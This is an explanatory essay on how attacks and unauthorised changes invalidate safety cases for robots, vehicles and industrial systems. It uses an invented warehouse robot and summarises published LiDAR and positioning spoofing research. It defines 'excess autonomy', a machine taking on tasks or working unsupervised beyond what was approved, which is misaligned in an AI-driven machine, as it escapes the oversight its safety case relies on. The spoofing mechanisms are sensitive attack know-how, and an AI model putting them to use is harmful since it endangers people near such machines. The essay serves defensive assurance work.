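# How attacks and unauthorised changes undermine safety cases for robots, vehicles and industrial systems

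## What a safety case assumes about a machine

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write it before a machine enters service, and a regulator, an independent assessor or a customer uses it to decide whether the machine may run. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) lists military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power among the fields that require explicit safety cases. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to machines that make decisions without direct human control.

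Every safety case relies on assumptions, which are statements it takes as true without proving them. It might assume that the floor is dry, or that the robot runs the same software the test team examined. Engineers have traditionally checked whether wear, accidents or human error could make these assumptions false, and much less often whether someone could do so deliberately. An attack or an unauthorised change can make an assumption false while every part of the machine still works, leaving any claim that depends on that assumption unsupported.

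### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Many safety cases use the claims-arguments-evidence form, which goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of argument. A claim is a statement about the system. Evidence, such as a test report or a calculation, establishes a fact. The argument is the rule that explains why the evidence is enough for the claim. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) adds "side claims", which state the justifications and assumptions the argument also needs.

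A machine from IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), an introduction by the International Electrotechnical Commission, will serve as a small example. It has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When a worker lifts the cover to clean the blade, a circuit cuts power to the motor and applies a brake. A hazard analysis might require the brake to act before the cover has risen more than 5 mm, and the blade to stop within 1 second. A safety case for the cleaning task could then run like this:

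- Claim: a worker who lifts the cover cannot touch a moving blade.
- Argument: a hand does not fit through a 5 mm gap, and it needs more than 1 second to reach the blade once the cover starts to rise.
- Evidence: measurements of the cover's travel and of the blade's stopping time.
- Assumption: the brake and the switch in the customer's factory match the ones on the test bench, and nobody has bypassed them.

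A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Engineers often phrase it as an "unless". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small drone whose battery charge is sufficient to complete the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates rebutting defeaters, which give a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, from undercutting defeaters, which only give a reason to doubt it. For the blade, a measured stopping time of 1.4 seconds would rebut the claim, while a faulty stopwatch would undercut it, because the blade may well stop in time but the measurements no longer show that it does.

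*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) identifies incorrect assumptions as one source of defeaters, alongside incomplete evidence, gaps in context and unforeseen interactions. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case remains incomplete until its authors have either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. That rule only helps with doubts that somebody has thought of. The 2025 taxonomy warns that safety cases often contain implicit assumptions, which lead to false confidence when reviewers overlook them. Published examples are also scarce. After searching twenty years of literature for safety arguments with defeaters, Gohar and colleagues ended up with six, including their own work on drones.

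### Faults, performance limits and attacks

A machine can hurt someone because a part broke, because it was never good enough for its task, or because somebody interfered with it. Engineers treat these as separate problems, with separate standards and often separate teams.

Functional safety deals with breakdowns and design errors. The IEC defines it as the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. A sensor that switches off a motor before it overheats is an example, while heat-resistant insulation is not, although it may protect against the same hazard. The sensor and its switch perform a safety function, which is one intended to prevent or limit a particular hazard. Safety functions usually work by putting the machine into a safe state, often standstill, when it cannot continue safely. The International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia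 gives the examples of removing power from a motor and opening a valve to relieve pressure.

Safety functions are subject to random hardware failures, which come from parts that degrade, and systematic failures, which come from mistakes in the specification, software, maintenance or later modifications. IEC (2022) cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems. Specification errors were the primary cause in 44% of them, design and implementation in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%, so most of the failures were present before the equipment entered service. Changes after commissioning accounted for another 20%. With only 34 incidents, these shares are rough, but they suggest that reliable components do not guarantee a safe function.

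A safety integrity level (SIL) limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. SIL 1, the lowest of four levels, corresponds to reducing risk by a factor of 10 to 100. Each higher level multiplies both limits by ten, so the range for SIL 4 is 10,000 to 100,000. In IEC's example, a hazard would kill one person about every 10 years if nothing guarded against it, and a SIL 1 function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lengthens that interval to about 800 years. A SIL applies to a particular safety function, so a robot's stopping function may have one, but the robot as a whole does not.

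None of this helps when a machine works exactly as designed and is still dangerous. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers that case for cars. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The perception software is not accurate enough, though no part has failed. The standard calls such a performance limit a functional insufficiency, a term that also covers gaps in the specification. It singles out functions that use machine learning as ones where these insufficiencies matter.

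Security is about deliberate interference. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish safety, which protects the environment from the system, from security, which protects the system from the environment. A car could brake for no reason because of a broken circuit, a misread sign or a forged signal. The hazard is the same in all three cases, but on their account the engineer must judge differently how likely it is to end in an accident, because they can no longer assume that nobody intends harm. The figure of 800 years in IEC's example accounts for breakdowns and mistakes, but not for a person who chooses when to interfere.

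### An invented warehouse robot

The machines of most interest here are what engineers call physical AI. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) says that the field has yet to agree on a definition, and proposes one that covers any artificial system that perceives, models and acts on the physical world through continuous feedback. For a safety case, it is enough to define physical AI more narrowly, as a machine that senses its surroundings, uses a learned model to choose actions, and carries them out physically.

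An invented warehouse robot serves as an example here. It has a wheeled base and one arm, and it carries plastic totes from shelves to packing stations. A vision-language-action model directs the base and the arm. This is a learned model that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. A fleet server assigns tasks, sends maps and can send any robot a stop command. The manufacturer sends new software and new versions of the model over the network.

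The robot also carries a laser scanner that meets a safety standard and works separately from the model. The scanner sweeps a flat plane just above the floor. If anything enters a set zone in front of the robot, a small dedicated controller stops the wheels and the arm, regardless of the model's output. This is the robot's main safety function, and its safe state is standstill with the brakes on.

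How large must the zone be? Suppose that the invented robot drives at no more than v = 1.5 m/s, that the scanner and its controller take t = 0.2 s to react, and that the brakes slow the robot at a = 1.5 m/s². The robot then travels

vt + v²/2a = 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05 m

before it stands still, which takes 1.2 s. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.92 m in that time. With 0.10 m added for the scanner's measuring error, the sum comes to 3.07 m, and the designers set the zone at 3.2 m. Nearly every number here depends on something outside the formula. The top speed is a software setting. The braking figure came from tests on a dry floor with a full load, and the measuring error from tests on a limited range of surfaces.

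The scanner's flat beam can miss a worker who leans in at shelf height, where the arm moves. For that hazard, the safety case relies on the cameras and the model to detect people, and on limits to the arm's speed and force.

All of these tests refer to an operating domain, which is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which the machine was assessed. Hawkins and colleagues treat the domain as a set of assumptions about when, where and under what conditions the machine will work, and ask engineers to write them down. In their example of an office robot, listing "walls" and "doors" is not detailed enough, because some sensors cannot detect walls or doors made of translucent material. The invented warehouse has the same problem if it hangs clear plastic curtains between its halls.

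Put together, the safety case for the invented robot rests on five assumptions.

1. The sensors report the world within known error. The scanner measures distance to within 0.10 m, and the cameras and model miss people no more often than they did in the tests.

2. The installed software and model are the assessed ones. Bloomfield and colleagues include a claim of this kind in their outline safety case for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump: the supply chain must deliver a device equivalent to the one that the evaluators examined. They call it a tricky claim to substantiate when digital systems undergo "small" changes. For a robot with remote updates it has to hold again after every update.

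3. The robot keeps to its assessed tasks, limits and supervision. The invented robot moves totes of up to 15 kg along marked aisles, and a human operator must approve each entry to the packing area. Hawkins and colleagues note that a machine may share responsibility with a person who monitors it and intervenes, and that engineers should define the split clearly.

4. Commands are genuine and arrive in time. An order to stop or to change route really comes from the fleet server or the operator, and it reaches the robot soon enough to matter.

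5. Stopping is safe. In an open aisle it almost always is. It may not be if the robot comes to rest across a fire exit, or with a heavy tote held above somebody's head.

### What counts as a security condition

A security condition is a state in which an attacker or an unauthorised act has made an assumption of the safety case false. Other problems look much the same to an observer, who might see only that the hypothetical robot's arm swung out while a worker was leaning into the shelf.

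The cause might be a component fault, such as a loose cable that leaves the model acting on the last image it received. Safety cases account for faults of this kind and normally include a failure rate and a way of detecting them.

A robot may also leave its operating domain for ordinary reasons. If somebody props open the door of a cold store and mist covers the robot's lenses, an assumption in the safety case becomes false without any unauthorised action. Hawkins and colleagues handle such cases with a separate claim that the machine remains sufficiently safe outside its defined operating context. This claim covers both planned handovers to a human operator and unplanned excursions.

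A vulnerability is a weakness, not an event. For example, the robot's internal network might accept images from any device connected to it. A security team should record that weakness, but until somebody uses it, the images are genuine and the assumption about the sensors remains true. The security condition begins when somebody uses the weakness to send the model images of an empty aisle where a worker is standing, even if the arm never hits anyone.

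The definition does not require malice. A technician who installs an unapproved model to clear a backlog of orders has created a security condition, even if the new model is better than the old one, because the installed model is no longer the assessed one. A programming error in an approved update is a systematic failure, which functional safety already covers, rather than a security condition. An operator who sees only the swinging arm cannot tell which of these happened.

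Four security conditions correspond to the first four assumptions. Manipulated perception means that somebody alters the scene or the signal so that the sensors or the model report something false. An unauthorised change means that the firmware (the low-level software that runs a device's hardware) or the learned model is no longer the version the assessors examined. Excess autonomy means that the machine takes on tasks, exceeds limits or works unsupervised in ways nobody assessed or approved. A compromised command path means that the machine obeys orders that did not come from their supposed sender, or that genuine orders arrive too late or not at all.

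The assumption that stopping is safe matters in all four conditions on this list, because stopping the machine is the usual response when someone suspects something is wrong. It is not listed as a separate condition.

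## How an attack can invalidate a safety argument without any component failing

Suppose somebody raises the invented warehouse robot's top speed from 1.5 to 2.0 m/s by changing one software setting. The scanner still detects a person at the edge of its 3.2 m zone, the controller still reacts in 0.2 s, and the brakes still slow the robot at 1.5 m/s². But the robot now needs 1.73 m and 1.53 s to stop, and a person walking towards it covers 2.45 m in that time. With the scanner's measuring error added, the zone would have to be 4.29 m deep. No part has failed, and the scanner, controller and brakes would all pass a self-test.

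The case against the robot's safety argument has four premises:

1. The evidence supports the safety claim only if an assumption A holds. Here the claim is that the robot stops before it touches anyone, and A is that it drives no faster than 1.5 m/s.
2. The engineers gathered their evidence for A without an adversary. They measured the speed of robots that nobody was tampering with.
3. An adversary can make A false while all diagnostics read normal.
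4. Nobody has shown that this happens rarely enough to meet the safety target.

If all four are true, they undercut the safety claim without rebutting it, like the faulty stopwatch in the blade example. They leave the claim unsupported without showing that it is false. The assurance team would have to stop the robot if the claim were false, but if it is only unsupported, they can look for the missing evidence or restrict the robot until they have some.

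Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018), in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, illustrate this distinction with rough numbers. They treat security threats as possible defeaters and divide an assessor's confidence in a safety case into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Their example starts with 0.70 belief, 0.20 disbelief and 0.10 uncertainty. Belief drops to 0.23 if nobody has assessed security, and also if an assessment has found an unacceptable risk. In the first case uncertainty rises to 0.70, while in the second disbelief rises to about 0.7. These figures depend on an illustrative update rule and weight, and don't measure real machines, but they show why a missing security assessment can weaken a safety case as much as one that finds an unacceptable risk.

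### What security changes in a safety case

Bloomfield and colleagues went through their outline safety case for a smart sensor or an infusion pump claim by claim to see what would have to change if it also had to cover malicious events. The top claim, that the deployed device delivers its service properly, splits into a claim about the present and a claim about the future. The claim about the present depends on claims about training, configuration and the supply chain, and ultimately about the device that the evaluators examined.

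The top claim already depends on the environment, but safety cases often leave the environment implicit. The paper argues that this is inadequate once security matters, and that the case should include a threat model describing who might attack, what resources they might have, and which protections outside the device the case relies on. It also suggests an explicit claim about resilience, since the device may have to recover from events that nobody foresaw.

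The claim that the supplied device is equivalent to the evaluated one keeps its wording, but the paper describes it as particularly significant for security. This is because all the test results concern the evaluated device, and only this claim extends them to the device in the customer's building. Someone who tampers with a delivery can therefore make every test report irrelevant to the installed device, even though the reports are still accurate.

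The claim about the future changes most. In the original outline, it covers benign events such as component failures and changes in the environment. The reworked version adds that the device or its operators will detect malicious events and respond to them. Attackers also improve while the installed protection stays the same, and according to the paper, this may greatly affect how long equipment can remain in service. A security control can become worthless overnight without any physical change, whereas a brake wears at a rate that engineers can measure and plan for.

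Other changes are smaller. The claim about configuration stands, but it needs more detail on independent checks and on who may use the configuration tools. That detail would cover the robot's speed setting. The evidence is also open to doubt, because a compromised development tool could be made to insert code or omit findings from its report. The revised argument also includes new claims that the device does not leak information useful to attackers and that nobody can use it to attack other systems.

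They conclude that a significant portion of a safety case has to address security explicitly. Their example is a skeleton safety case for a generic device, so it cannot show how much work this would take for a real product. But the changes follow from the structure of the argument, so any safety case with a similar structure would need most of them.

### A recent safety case for a learned driving system

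Thirteen years later, *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presented a safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives a simulated car. Its top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The goal applies when SimLingo runs in a closed loop in the CARLA driving simulator, with a camera as its sensor and with vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. The hazard analysis also assumes that SimLingo is in "action mode".

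None of these conditions concerns security. Much of the case is an argument that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions, such as an order to reverse when somebody may be behind the car. The paper does not discuss whether an instruction really came from the passenger, whether the camera images are genuine, or whether the installed model is the one that was evaluated, and it leaves adversarial instructions to future work.

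The condition about random behaviour matters because random traffic will seldom produce the one scene in which a model fails badly, while an attacker would look for that scene. A good result in random traffic is therefore weak evidence of safety in traffic that somebody has arranged. Leaving out security assumptions endangers nobody as long as SimLingo stays in a simulator. But the paper also offers its argument patterns for reuse, and a team that applied them to a real car would have to add those assumptions itself.

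General guidance does not necessarily fill this gap. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025), co-written by engineers from the truck maker MAN and the inspection company TÜV SÜD, sets out ten requirements for the structure of a safety argument for automated vehicles. They require arguments about hazards, the whole lifecycle, safety culture, and compliance with laws and standards. None mentions security, although a standard that the developer chooses to follow could require it. The paper also notes that the safety argument published by Aurora, a developer of self-driving vehicles, gives no evidence for its claims because it is meant for communication with outsiders. Companies may well treat security more thoroughly in their internal safety cases, but outsiders have little to check.

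### How much exposure a safety target allows

A safety target is usually a maximum rate of hazardous events per hour of operation. If a machine spends a share q of its time compromised, its overall rate is

h = (1 − q)b + qc

where b is the rate in normal operation and c the rate while compromised. To keep h at or below a target T that lies between b and c, the share has to satisfy

q ≤ (T − b) / (c − b).

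Suppose, for illustration, that the invented robot has a target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, or one in about 1,100 years of continuous operation. Suppose also that, while the speed setting is wrong, somebody steps too close in front of the robot once every 100 hours, so c is 10⁻² per hour. If normal operation contributed no risk, q would have to stay below 10⁻⁵, or about five minutes a year. If ordinary faults already accounted for half the target, the limit would fall to a little over two and a half minutes a year.

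The result depends heavily on how dangerous the compromised machine is. With the same target and b set to zero, the limits are:

| Hazardous events per hour while compromised | Largest allowed share of time | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 seconds |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 5 minutes |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 9 hours |

More reliable components hardly help. They reduce b, but even with a perfect scanner and perfect brakes, the robot in the example could operate in a compromised state for only five minutes a year. The share q is roughly the frequency of compromises multiplied by how long each one lasts (the dwell time). If a wrong speed setting went unnoticed for 30 days, the robot would stay within that limit only if this happened no more than about once in 8,200 years.

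The formula can underestimate the risk because it assumes that hazardous events occur at a steady rate during a compromise. An attacker who can choose the moment may cause harm within seconds. Quick detection is then of little use, and the risk depends mainly on how often compromises occur. If every compromise led immediately to a hazardous event, the robot in the example could be allowed at most one compromise in 1,100 years.

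### Objections to the premises

An attack cannot make every assumption false. If the hypothetical robot's gearing made it physically impossible to drive faster than 1.5 m/s, measurements taken without an adversary would be good evidence about its speed under a software attack. The second premise would still be true, but it would not weaken the safety case. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each assumption, and it is strongest where an assumption depends on software, data or people's behaviour.

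A safety claim may also have more than one source of support, but a second source protects the claim from an attack only if the same attack cannot remove both. Nigam and colleagues describe an airbag that inflates only if a crash sensor and a gyroscope both indicate a crash, so a single false signal does not set it off. This works well against random faults because two independent sensors seldom fail together. But an attacker could falsify both signals or tamper with the component that compares them.

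Many diagnostics look for signs of accidental faults, so they can miss an attack. A cyclic redundancy check, for example, is a number that the sender computes from a message so that the receiver can detect accidental corruption. Someone who deliberately alters the message can compute a new number to match, and the check passes. A message authentication code works similarly but depends on a secret key, so it can detect deliberate changes as long as the key stays secret. Whether the third premise holds therefore depends on the diagnostic.

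Whether an attack invalidates a safety argument also depends on whether it would work on the real machine. In 2013, the security researcher Hugo Teso demonstrated remote control of a simulated aircraft from an Android phone. In a 2016 article, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the simulation was not realistic and that the attack would not work on certified flight systems. A critic who says that an assumption can be broken needs evidence too, because otherwise any safety case could be rejected on the basis of an imagined attack.

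#### "Security is taken care of at the perimeter"

Safety engineers may answer that keeping attackers out is someone else's job. IEC's technical report *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), known as IEC TR 63069, supports this division of labour. Security specialists establish a "security environment", which the report defines as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". According to Ladkin's *IEC TR 63069* (2019), a post to a system safety mailing list, safety engineers analyse hazards inside this environment on the assumption that security is assured. The idea is still current, as the German standards body DIN began a project in April 2025, *Framework for safety and security*, to produce a technical specification, also numbered 63069, with requirements as well as recommendations.

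The OPC Foundation, an industry body, publishes a specification for safety communication between industrial devices. It requires a suitable security environment and a threat analysis of the final application, but it contains no measures against attacks, and its compliance tests do not cover security. A supplier can do little more than assume a suitable environment, because it does not know which factory will use the device. But a device can pass every test without anyone checking that assumption, so whoever assembles the final system must check it.

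Ladkin's main complaint is that IEC TR 63069 does not call for a check that the security assessment is complete. He gave an example the year before in *"Protected" Environments* (2018). A control computer and the machine it controls are in separate buildings, connected by cables and perhaps a repeater. Engineers who take security as given will protect the messages against accidental corruption but see no need to encrypt them. An employee with access to the repeater can then alter the messages. Thomas (2019), replying to Ladkin under the same title, says that defining a secure environment does not help anyone build one or prove that they have one.

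The *Code of Practice Cyber Security and Safety* (2020), which Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) wrote with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, says that engineers can no longer assume a trusted environment and should always expect an adverse one. An IEC specification (2023) on the security of machine safety controls covers malicious acts but excludes rewiring, exchanged components and physical bypasses. A factory that set its security perimeter from that document alone would have no plan for an insider who physically tampers with the controls.

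A perimeter can be excellent protection, but the original argument still applies to the safety case. "No attacker gets inside" is itself an assumption, and the four premises apply to it as they do to any other.

#### "Nobody can know how often attacks happen"

The fourth premise seems to require something impossible. Engineers estimate fault rates from large numbers of similar parts, but attackers choose their targets and learn from each other. Nigam and colleagues think the usual calculations, based on fault probabilities, no longer make sense once attacks are included. Rowland, Sladek and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a New IEC Technical Report on Cybersecurity Risk Management*, report that nuclear power plants lack the statistics to estimate how likely a cyberattack is to start an accident. The industry therefore bases a system's protection almost entirely on how bad the consequences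 would be. A critic who insists on an attack frequency when nobody can supply one will reject every safety case, including the good ones.

A team can do without the frequency in two ways. One is to work from the exposure bound, which sets what the design has to achieve. It may be much easier to make a wrong speed setting less dangerous than to prove that the invented robot spends less than five minutes a year with one, which may be hopeless. If a mechanical limit brought the rate while compromised down to the target, q could take any value up to 1, and nobody would have to predict an attacker's behaviour. That settles only this one assumption, and somebody still has to justify the figure for the compromised rate.

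The other way is to state a design-basis threat, a description of the insiders and outsiders that the protection has to withstand. This narrows the claim. For example, a safety case might claim that the robot stops in time even if an attacker controls the warehouse's office network, but make no claim about an attacker who can open the robot's casing. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend stating claims in this form and justifying that the chosen attacks adequately represent the possible ones. Ladkin similarly prefers a definition from the European standards body ETSI because it ties the security environment to a list of threats, so a safety engineer can see which ones are missing.

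Choosing which threat to assume still takes judgement. Rowland and colleagues list uncertainty about adversaries among eleven challenges for nuclear operators, and a real attacker may be more capable than the one described, even on the day the description is published. But a written description gives an assessor specific assumptions to challenge, which an unqualified claim that the robot is safe does not. Present evidence does not support such a claim.

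### Should safety and security share one argument?

Differences in expertise and pace are reasons to keep safety and security arguments separate. Nigam and colleagues doubt that a single combined model is practical, because safety engineers are not security experts and security engineers use different methods. IET contrasts the dynamic nature of security with the static nature of safety analysis. If both arguments shared one document, a newly discovered software weakness could reopen an argument about brakes that an assessor had approved the month before. With separate arguments, the security team can respond the same day without changing the brake calculation, provided that the assumptions linking the two arguments still hold.

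A change on one side can break those assumptions. Suppose the security team for the invented robot adds an authentication check to the messages between the scanner and the controller, and the check takes 0.1 s. The reaction time rises from 0.2 to 0.3 s, so the zone now has to be 3.38 m deep instead of 3.07 m. The designers had set it at 3.2 m, so a sensible security improvement has made the zone too shallow, and neither team would notice from its own documents.

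Safety measures can also weaken security. Bloomfield and colleagues found that many industrial systems stop when something goes wrong, which is good for safety but makes it relatively easy for an attacker to put them out of service. They add a commercial argument for integrating safety and security: customers do not want to pay twice for assurance, or to discover a conflict so late that they must redesign the system. As an example of the possible savings, Nigam and colleagues note that messages that already carry an authentication code may not need a separate check for accidental corruption. The IET adds that in many companies, responsibility for safety and security risks only comes together among managers so senior that they may lack the technical knowledge to settle a dispute.

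The argument for integrating safety and security is convincing for decisions, but much less so for documents. Nigam and colleagues propose that each team keep its own models and pass results back and forth until the remaining risk is acceptable. IET asks for a coherent and balanced treatment of safety and security, without calling for complete integration. Either arrangement can work if the safety case lists each security assumption as a claim, along with the person responsible for it and the events that would reopen it. For the invented robot, one such claim might be that nobody can raise the speed limit alone. The security team would supply the evidence, and any change to the access rules would require the claim to be reviewed again.

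## Manipulated perception

Manipulated perception violates the first assumption in the hypothetical warehouse robot's safety case, that its sensors report the world within known error. An attacker can manipulate perception without touching the robot or its network, by sending false signals to a sensor, placing a pattern in the scene that makes the model err, or putting up text that the model reads as an instruction.

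### Attacks, weather and faults

Some surfaces cause sensor errors without any attack. LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, may miss a polished steel door that deflects the pulse away. If the deflected pulse hits a second object and returns via the door, the sensor registers that object at a false position behind the door. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary mirrors to cause both errors deliberately. Designers should have allowed for the building's own doors, which are part of the operating domain, but a mirror that somebody leans against a shelf to hide a pallet creates a security condition, even though the laser data may look the same.

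The cause of a perception failure determines which evidence applies. Fog does not depend on where workers are standing, and a new kind of packaging confuses the model wherever it appears, so a test team can sample such conditions and estimate how often they lead to a missed person. That estimate does not cover attacks, because an attacker chooses the place and time. A self-test can often find a faulty sensor, but a sensor under attack may well pass because it has correctly measured the light that reached it.

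An operator who notices a missed detection can narrow down the cause. If one robot makes the same error throughout the building, that suggests a fault in the robot. If every robot makes it at the same spot, that suggests something in the scene. Neither pattern proves that anyone caused the error deliberately. But if every robot misses people at one spot, the first assumption is false there, and the team can restrict the robots in that area before it knows why.

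### False signals to a sensor

A LiDAR computes distance as d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. Light travels about 0.3 m in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives 20 nanoseconds early makes an object appear 3 m too close. The formula is only valid if the echo came from the sensor's own pulse. An attacker can spoof the sensor, which means supplying a false signal that it processes as genuine, by firing suitably timed laser pulses at it. These pulses can add points where there is no object. To remove an object, the attacker can use false echoes to move its points to a distance that the software ignores, or send so many pulses that random readings replace the true echoes.

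Earlier demonstrations on moving targets reached at most 5 km/h, from no more than 15 m away. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, extended this to 60 km/h and 110 m. On a private road, a human driver drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian who stood 2 m beside the lane. The spoofing device stood at the roadside, 10 m from the pedestrian. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds and recorded how often the detection software missed the pedestrian. These are the shares of misses at 60 km/h for two sensors, next to the shares without an attack:

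| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

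With the Livox sensor, the attack caused nearly all the misses between 20 and 60 m. Sato and colleagues take 20 m as the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. If the software first detected a pedestrian in the car's lane at 20 m and took half a second to start braking, the car would still be travelling at about 39 km/h when it reached them.

The results for the Hesai sensor are less clear. It uses pulse fingerprinting to reject echoes that do not match a pattern in its own pulses, so the researchers needed a modified attack and some knowledge of how the sensor scans. The attack worked at long range, but between 20 and 30 m the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without it. The researchers attribute the attack's reduced effect at this range to their device, which often failed to pick up the sensor's laser. A detector that misses a standing pedestrian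 that often at that distance could not support a safety case even without an attack, so this part of the trial is better evidence about hiding people far away than about causing collisions.

Many recent sensors also vary the timing of their pulses at random, which defeats attacks that have to predict the next pulse. Sato and colleagues injected a false wall of about 1,000 points in front of a car at 60 km/h, but they used an older sensor because the attack requires a fixed scan pattern. Manufacturers introduced random timing and fingerprinting to stop sensors from interfering with each other, and the researchers urge them to strengthen both for security. Fingerprinting can only be strengthened so far, because a more elaborate fingerprint takes more pulses per measurement, and the extra laser power may harm people's eyes. Neither feature should help much against a mirror, since the sensor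 receives its own genuine pulses by a longer route.

None of the runs at 60 km/h involved a self-driving car. The researchers tested self-driving at much lower speeds, using a small test vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. At 5 km/h, the vehicle normally stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock car, but under attack it hit the mock car. A claim that a self-driving car would hit somebody at 60 km/h therefore combines two experiments with different sensors and software. The inference is reasonable for a vehicle that depends on a single LiDAR, although the researchers acknowledge that robotaxi companies may have their own protections.

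They also did not test the kind of industrial safety scanner that the invented robot carries, so the robot's designers could not conclude from these trials that their scanner is vulnerable. To claim that it is not vulnerable, the designers would need their own test or evidence from the manufacturer.

### False positions

Machines also use sensors to work out where they are. A satellite-positioning receiver computes its position from the arrival times of radio signals, so an attacker can shift that position by transmitting forged signals. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, describes "carry-off" attacks, which gradually overpower the genuine signals so that the position drifts without a visible jump. Attackers can often control the error only to within metres, and most autonomous vehicles combine satellite positions with data from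 other sensors. But *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that an error of only 0.29 m may be enough for a car to leave its lane on an ordinary road, or 0.74 m on a highway.

Satellite reception is usually poor inside a warehouse, so a robot there can instead calculate its movement from how walls and shelves appear to shift between LiDAR scans. False points distort that calculation. Nagata and colleagues simulated attacks from 100 positions along each of three routes and counted an attack as successful if the position error reached 3 m. Averaged over three positioning programs, 87.2% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 22.8% for an earlier method. In an indoor trial with real hardware, the success rate was close to 100%, but that figure came from processing each recording 100 times with different random starting values rather than from 100 separate attacks.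 The method requires a known scan pattern, so random pulse timing should make it less effective.

A position error of 3 m could be serious for the invented robot even if its safety scanner works perfectly. An operator has to approve each entry to the packing area, and the robot can only request approval at the right place if its position estimate is correct.

### From a false reading to a collision

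A false sensor reading causes harm only if the error gets through the software between the sensor and the brakes. In a typical self-driving car, fusion combines the readings of several sensors, tracking links detections of the same object over time, prediction extrapolates the object's path, and planning selects the car's actions. Zhang and colleagues drew graphs of the attacks in their review to show the conditions under which an error passes from one stage to the next.

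In one example, an attacker adds a false vehicle to a car's LiDAR data to make the car brake. A false vehicle directly in front of the car is hard to create, because a nearby object should produce a dense cloud of points that spoofing equipment cannot easily imitate. A moving one farther away is easier to create. If it remains after sensor fusion and persists over several frames, the tracking software treats it as a real vehicle. The prediction software may then extend its path until it crosses the car's own, and the planner orders hard braking even though no false vehicle has appeared at close range.

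Most attacks have to overcome several barriers. When a vehicle combines sensors, a camera may still detect an object that is missing from the LiDAR data. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had evaluated only 4 under sensor fusion, so the success rates for the other 55 are weak evidence about vehicles that use it. Tracking also tolerates occasional missed detections, so an attacker who wants to hide an object has to do so in nearly every frame. Weather, lighting and ignorance of the target's exact software make it hard for an attacker to produce precisely the error they want.

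Some barriers to attack come from ordinary engineering decisions. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, smooths the paths of tracked objects and may not predict a path for an object that moves too slowly. One published attack makes a parked car appear about to move. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo would not have predicted a path for that car, so a test on a simplified copy of the software can exaggerate the danger.

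The size of a perception error can understate the danger, because later stages of the software sometimes make the error worse. In a proof of concept on recorded traffic data, Zhang and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history, and the software stopped predicting where the car would go. In another test, an error of less than 1 m in the vehicle's estimate of its own position made the software predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

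The review covers systems with separate stages and leaves out models that go directly from images to actions, such as the one the invented robot uses. The robot's designers cannot assume that a tracker will compensate for a few false frames, because the robot may not have one. They would need to test how the model responds to brief false readings, or make sure that a person's safety does not depend on the model.

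### When one attack defeats both sensors

Engineers often combine two sensors to achieve a low rate of missed people. Suppose that each sensor misses 1 person in 1,000, and that the misses are independent. Both sensors then miss the same person in 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ of demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the machine has to detect somebody. An attack can be a common cause, which is a single event that defeats several protections counted as independent. If an attack is under way in a share q of demands, and it blinds both sensors with probability k, the total rate of misses is approximately

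10⁻⁶ + qk.

For an attack that is present in 1 of 10,000 demands and blinds both sensors half the time, qk is 10⁻⁴ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁵. This is fifty times the rate from independent misses. Making each sensor ten times more reliable would reduce the first term to 10⁻⁸ but hardly change the total. A third sensor would not help if the same attack blinded it too.

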